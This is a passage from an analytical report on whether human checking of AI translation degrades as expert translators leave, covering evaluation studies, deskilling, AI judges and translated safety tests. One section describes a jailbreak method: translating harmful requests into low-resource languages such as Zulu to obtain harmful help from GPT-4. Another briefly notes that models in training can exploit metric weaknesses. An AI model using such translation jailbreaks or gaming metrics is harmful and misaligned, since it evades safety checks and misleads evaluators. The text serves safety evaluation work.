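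Payment for data would have replaced only a small part of the lost income. A freelancer who earned €30,000 a year and then suffered the average loss found in the platform study would be €8,900 worse off. A 5% surcharge for training rights on the remaining €21,100 of work would bring in about €1,050.

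## Whether checking AI gets worse when experts leave

A translator who leaves the profession is also no longer available to check machine translations. This matters for human oversight, which means people checking AI outputs well enough to find errors and have them corrected.

The argument that oversight will decline begins with the claim that strong AI output needs skilled checkers because its remaining errors are hard to see. People learn to see those errors by doing the work themselves, and AI is taking that work away. Checking would therefore get worse, while developers kept training and judging their models on the opinions of earlier experts. A critic can deny any of these steps, or reply that machines will do the checking instead.

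### What professionals notice and others miss

In March 2018 Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professionals did. Bilingual crowd workers had scored the translations one sentence at a time, and the scores for human and machine translations did not differ significantly. For *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), Läubli, Sennrich and Volk showed the same translations to eight professional translators with nearly 14 years of experience on average. Four compared the meaning with the Chinese source, and four judged only the English. Both groups judged some texts as single sentences and others as whole articles.

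| What the professionals judged | Preferred the human translation (ties excluded) |
|---|---|
| Meaning, single sentences | 86 of 189 (46%) |
| Meaning, whole articles | 104 of 178 (58%) |
| English, single sentences | 106 of 172 (62%) |
| English, whole articles | 99 of 143 (69%) |

When the professionals compared single sentences, they could not tell which translation kept the meaning better, so they did no better than the crowd workers. Reading whole articles exposed more errors, because a reader can't notice from one sentence that a name keeps changing. In an article about a Chinese app, the human translator always wrote "WeChat Move the Car", while the machine used three different names, including "Twitter Move Car".

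This experiment had no lay raters, so it is better evidence about context than about expertise. A follow-up, *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020), also examined the choice of raters and found that professionals could tell human from machine translations where non-experts could not.

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues at Google, 2021) compared the two groups on a much larger scale. The study used ten translations of each text from the 2020 WMT competition, including two or three by humans. Crowd workers rated every segment from 0 to 6. Six professionals used the same scale, and six others marked errors under MQM. The ranks below are for four of the ten Chinese-English translations.

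| Translation | Crowd workers, 0–6 scale | Professionals, 0–6 scale | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | 2nd | 1st | 1st |
| Human B | 7th | 2nd | 2nd |
| VolcTrans (machine) | 5th | 3rd | 3rd |
| THUNLP (machine) | 1st | 7th | 7th |

The professionals ranked the translation systems in almost the same order with the simple scale as with MQM, so the difference came mainly from who did the rating. But Freitag and colleagues also found that the better automatic metrics agreed with the professionals more closely than crowd workers did. So software could already replace an unskilled human grader in 2021.

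Machine translation has improved greatly since then. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) studied English-Russian translations from the 2024 competition, seven by leading systems and one by a human. They compared the marks of WMT's own annotators with those of two groups they recruited: native Russian speakers with advanced English, who were not required to have any training in translation, and 13 professional linguists.

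| Checkers | Median time per segment | Errors marked | Major errors | Minor errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT annotators | 34 seconds | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| Bilingual evaluators | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 | 1.68 | 1.66 |
| Professional linguists | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 | 1.74 | 2.59 |

Time and care explain much of this. The bilingual evaluators used the same scheme as WMT's annotators, but spent about four times as long and marked five times as many errors. The professionals marked hardly any more major errors than the bilingual evaluators, and most of the extra errors they marked were minor. But the two groups often disagreed about where the errors were, and the bilingual evaluators caught only 52% of those the professionals marked. Skill can't account for the whole difference, because the professionals used a different scheme, took longer and earned twice as much per hour.

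The minor errors matter when developers want to know which of several good systems is best. WMT's scores for these texts left seven of the eight translations statistically tied, but the professionals could separate nearly all of them. They rated two AI systems above the human translation for accuracy and ranked the human translation first for fluency.

WMT has since tried to make its evaluation more demanding. For the 2025 competition, which covered 60 systems, the organizers chose difficult texts and had professional annotators check translations in half of the 30 language pairs (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*).

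Literary translation seems to need expertise more. In *How good are LLMs for literary translation, really?* (2025), Zhang, Zhao and Eger compared published translations with the output of nine machine systems. Student evaluators using Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a checklist of translation errors, rated nearly 60% of the human translations as no better than the machine ones. When evaluators instead picked the best and worst versions, they judged the human translation better in 80 to 100% of cases. A checklist of errors probably misses much of what makes a literary translation good, such as its rhythm or an unexpected choice of word.

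Experts still notice things that others miss, but their advantage in finding serious errors in ordinary text is smaller than the argument assumes. A careful bilingual person with enough time can find many of those errors.

### Does working with AI weaken skill?

The best-known measurement of lost skill is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish clinics. The clinics had introduced an AI system to point out possible growths during colonoscopies, which are examinations of the bowel with a camera. In the three months before the system arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% among the 648 patients they examined without AI. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

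A fall of six percentage points would be serious if it came entirely from lost skill, but the study can't establish that. It compared different patients before and after, and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The doctors also found adenomas in 25.3% of the patients they examined with AI, lower than their earlier rate without it. Unless the system made them worse, something else must have changed too, such as the mix of patients or the workload.

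Randomized experiments provide stronger evidence about people who are still learning. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some of nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students a chatbot for practising mathematics. Those students did 48% better than the others on the practice problems, but 17% worse on an exam without the chatbot. A version that offered hints designed by teachers avoided most of the harm. Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use AI averaged 50% on a test about the library, and the others averaged 67%.

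AI can therefore keep beginners from learning a skill, depending on how they use it. It is less clear how far this applies to translators. A post-editor still reads the source and the translation, and so practises checking every day. But a fluent draft may stop a beginner from thinking of better versions, and low pay encourages them to accept it. A beginner who has never had to choose between several translations of a sentence may find it hard to see when the machine's version is wrong.

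### Fewer places to learn the work

The Chinese translators quoted earlier said beginners were shut out, but there are better figures for other occupations. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen analysed records from ADP, a large US payroll company. Since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. Older workers in the same occupations had kept their jobs.

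We would expect that pattern if AI replaced beginners first, but other causes may have contributed. Humlum and Vestergaard used Danish records up to 2024 and found that chatbots had practically no effect on earnings or working hours in 11 exposed occupations. Neither study measures how many people are learning to translate.

Falling enrolment could reduce the number of future experts even before AI can do their work, because students choose courses based on the job market they expect years later. In August 2025 Middlebury College announced that it would wind down its graduate programmes in Monterey, California, home to one of the best-known US schools for translators and interpreters, after years of deficits and falling enrolment. AI can't be the only reason for such declines, because the Modern Language Association counted 16.6% fewer US college enrolments in foreign languages in 2021 than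 in 2016, and ChatGPT was not released until 2022.

Theoretical physicists now face a similar problem with training. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations. Many of these adapt a method from an earlier paper to a new case, which is also a common exercise for new graduate students. The researchers write that it no longer makes sense to give a beginner such a problem for its result, because an agent can get it more easily. A supervisor can still assign one for practice.

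A translation course can make the same choice and have students translate texts that a machine could handle. An agency has much less reason to, because it would have to pay both the beginner and the person who corrects the beginner's work. Universities, public translation services or professional associations would probably have to pay for the practice that clients used to fund unintentionally.

### AI judges in place of human graders

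Losing experts matters less if AI can find errors as well as they can. The strongest evidence that it can comes from *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026), which introduces AI judges called ORBIT. Professional linguists independently marked the errors in 600 English-Russian translations. The team then compared the linguists' marks with those of another expert, other human checkers and the AI judges.

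| Checker | Expert-marked errors also found | Own marks that matched an expert's | Severe errors found | Pairs of translations ranked correctly | Cost per 10,000 segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another expert | 46.8% | 44.3% | 65.3% | 75.3% | $48,920 |
| Bilingual evaluator | 39.3% | 47.1% | 55.7% | 68.0% | $6,500 |
| WMT annotator | 12.3% | 61.9% | 26.6% | 42.7% | – |
| One AI model (GPT-5.4) | 51.5% | 46.2% | 74.7% | 67.0% | $85 |
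| Three AI models combined | 60.3% | 45.8% | 82.0% | 69.3% | $1,720 |

The AI judges found more of the expert-marked errors than another expert did, and about the same share of their marks matched the first expert's. Experts were better at judging which of two translations had the less serious errors overall, though Gemini 3.1 Pro came very close on its own, with 74.7%. Today's strongest models are newer than any of these, so the gap may well be smaller now.

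Experts agreed with one another on fewer than half of the errors, so we should be cautious about treating one expert's opinion as the truth. An AI judge that disagrees with an expert may be wrong, or it may have identified something the expert missed.

The judges still depended on a small amount of human expertise. Each received only two worked examples, taken from texts in which several professionals had agreed on the errors. A few careful experts can be more useful for this purpose than a large archive of hasty judgments. In an earlier version of the judge, carefully chosen examples raised the combined score for errors found and marks matched from 39.3 to 44.8, while ordinary WMT annotations lowered it to 37.0.

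Small models may also be good enough for some purposes. Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues report in *CompactQE* that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters agree well with humans when comparing whole translation systems. A hospital or law firm could run such a model itself, without sending confidential documents to an AI company.

The results are less encouraging across a wider range of languages. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026), a study from Apple, tested four models on texts that included 70 language pairs. AI judges sometimes agreed with humans as well as humans agreed with one another, but in most settings neither the AI judges nor the humans were reliable. On one public set of translations, the best model was nearly as close to a human annotator on major errors as another human was (0.43 against 0.45 on a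 scale from 0 to 1). For minor errors, which developers need to find when they compare very good systems, the figures were 0.17 and 0.33. All four models failed completely to match the annotators' marks for untranslated text. The study used Gemini 2.5 Flash and three open models, so stronger models would probably do better.

AI and people may work best together. Almaghout and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which annotators marked 1.6 errors per segment when they could see an AI's suggestions and 0.5 when they couldn't, and the budget fell by 24%. This reduces the number of annotators needed, but the remaining ones must be able to tell whether the AI is right, because someone who accepts every suggestion isn't checking the AI's work.

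### Older judgments and machine-made references

Developers evaluate their translation models with metrics such as MetricX and COMET, which were trained on earlier human ratings. Many of those ratings were of weaker translations than today's models produce. An outdated standard can mislead developers because, as Dhaipule and colleagues point out, a better translation can score lower simply for differing from an old post-edit.

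Some of the human-written translations used to check AI are already disappearing. WMT (2026) announced that any reference translations for its 2026 quality estimation task would be machine output that people had post-edited or software had selected. Human annotators still judge the competing systems.

*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes building reference translations for 16 language pairs, ten of which had none made or edited by humans. Seven AI models translated 3,277 documents, and three metrics scored the results. The first selection method chose 154 documents that a language detector identified as being in the wrong language, though nine of these were probably correct Indonesian that the detector mistook for Malay. Of 198 documents meant to be in Kazakh, 54 were in another language, nearly always Russian. Liu and colleagues found that models in training can exploit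 the same weakness in metrics, but here it appeared just from choosing the highest score.

A penalty for using the wrong language removed all 154. Choosing between good translations was harder. The metrics agreed strongly over the whole collection because they could all detect a broken translation. Among the translations that humans had rated best in 2025, the correlation with human scores was 0.50 for MetricX, 0.17 for xCOMET and 0.07 for CometKiwi. Human evaluators later scored some of the new references up to 17 points lower, on a 100-point scale, than the strongest competing systems. This happened where the selection method had not chosen translations from the leading models.

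Automatic metrics therefore tend to fail when the systems being compared are most closely matched. Kanojia and colleagues needed human judgments to discover this, but a sample was enough, and they did not need a human translation of every document.

### Safety tests in other languages

A safety test measures how often a model helps with dangerous requests. Developers write many of these tests in English and translate them by machine. If nobody who knows the language reviews the translation, errors in it can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

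In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach used Google Translate to put 520 harmful English requests into other languages, then translated GPT-4's answers back into English to grade them. GPT-4 gave harmful help for 53% of the requests in Zulu, compared with about 1% in English. This was a real safety problem, but the researchers also had to classify about 30% of the Zulu answers as unclear, and roughly two thirds of those in Hmong. An unclear answer may mean that the model didn't understand the request or that the translation ruined a clear answer, and a Hmong speaker could often have told which.

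The Kazakh documents suggest how much a test could be off. Suppose a model helps with 20% of dangerous requests in Kazakh but only 2% in Russian, and 27% of a supposedly Kazakh test is actually in Russian, the same share as in those documents:

measured rate = (0.73 × 20%) + (0.27 × 2%) = about 15%

The developer would underestimate the problem by a quarter. A language detector would catch this mistake, but it would miss a translation that turns slang for a drug into the name of a harmless household product. The model would then answer a harmless question, and the test would count a failure, or a pass if the judge looked only at the reply.

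Nobody keeps a reliable count of how many developers have their translated safety tests reviewed. One translator could review a test of 500 short requests in perhaps a week or two, a small cost for a company about to release a model in the test's language. The European Commission chose human translators for EU MMLU, and there is at least as good a reason to hire them for safety tests.

### When the machine corrects the expert

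*TheoPhysEval* provides the strongest reason to doubt that oversight must always rely on human experts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 49 of the 50 problems correctly, at an average cost of under $3 each. A world expert would typically have needed up to a day for one problem, and no physicist could have attempted more than a fraction of them. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more answers wrong, but when they examined these with the experts who had supplied the problems, they found the mistakes in the experts' own solutions.

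In each of those cases, the experts could recognize the correct answer once they looked again. This is an important point for the optimists, because checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. Someone less skilled than the AI may still be able to follow its reasoning and confirm that it works. Without any experts, though, the test would have marked right answers as wrong, unless a second AI had found the errors in the answer key. Without web access, Astra failed three more problems and wrongly declared two of them impossible to solve.

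Checking can go further in mathematics, because software can verify a proof step by step. AI agents have solved famous open problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and OpenAI released a formal proof of that result. A reader who trusts the proof checker doesn't have to trust the AI that wrote the proof. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, but that is far less work than checking every step.

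Much professional work has no such test. Chandra and colleagues note that a calculation with a definite answer comes late in physics research, after somebody has chosen a question worth asking. In their experience, agents asked to propose new problems focus on details physicists find uninteresting. They can't quantify this impression, and it may change quickly.

Translation includes judgments of several kinds, and experts are much easier to replace in some than in others.

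| Question | How someone can settle it | Need for human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text in the right language, with all its numbers and markup? | Simple software | Very low |
| Does a sentence change the meaning? | Comparison with the source, by a person or an AI judge | Falling, at least in well-tested languages |
| Does the style suit this client? | The client's rules and past decisions | Moderate, since AI can learn from examples |
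| Will the text work for these readers? | Reactions of people from that community | High, though not only for translators |
| Is the remaining risk acceptable? | A decision by those responsible for any harm | Experts advise, but others may decide |

A hospital leaflet might tell seriously ill patients to discuss dying with their doctor. An accurate translation could still be a mistake if most of its readers expect a doctor to approach the family first. Comparing it with the source won't reveal the problem. A translator from the community might notice it at once, and an AI judge might too, since models know a good deal about different cultures. But the hospital can only find out whether the AI is right by asking people who would read the leaflet. They don't have to be translators, so cultural fit is more a reason to keep people involved than to keep every translation job.

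Deciding how much risk is acceptable is a separate task. An AI judge might estimate that one leaflet in 5,000 will contain a dangerous error. The hospital must still decide whether that is low enough, given what a human check costs and what patients lose if they get no translation at all. Better error detection can inform that decision but can't make anyone accountable for it. The decision doesn't require a translator, but someone who has seen how a busy nurse can miss a mistranslated dose will usually give better advice.

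### How many checkers are enough?

Testing models takes fewer experts than the argument suggests. Google's 2021 study relied on small groups of professionals, and the first Russian study used 13. Popov and colleagues estimate in *Beyond Prompts* that one expert pass over 10,000 segments takes about 3,500 hours, roughly a year's work for two people. In a widely spoken language, a profession could lose half its members and still have enough people for this work, provided developers paid them properly.

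Checking everyday output takes far more people. At five minutes a page, checking the 891 million pages that eTranslation handled in 2025 would have taken more than 42,000 people working full-time. Nobody would have checked most of that text anyway, and much of it probably didn't need checking.

For now, checking is getting worse mostly because clients pay for less of it, or pay so little that post-editors can't afford to read closely. A client who wants a careful check can usually find someone to do it, because many experienced translators have lost work. A shortage of skill would come later, when experienced people retire and too few beginners have replaced them. AI judges may have improved enough by then to check many texts, and recent evidence makes that seem quite likely for ordinary translation between large languages.

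Smaller languages are more exposed to the loss of experts. Almaghout and colleagues found that human annotators agreed less with one another in languages with little data, and the metrics' worst errors in choosing references also involved languages such as Kazakh and Belarusian. These languages have fewer professionals, so losing just a few could leave a developer with nobody to test an AI judge against. The judge's mistakes would then go unnoticed, whether or not it was improving.
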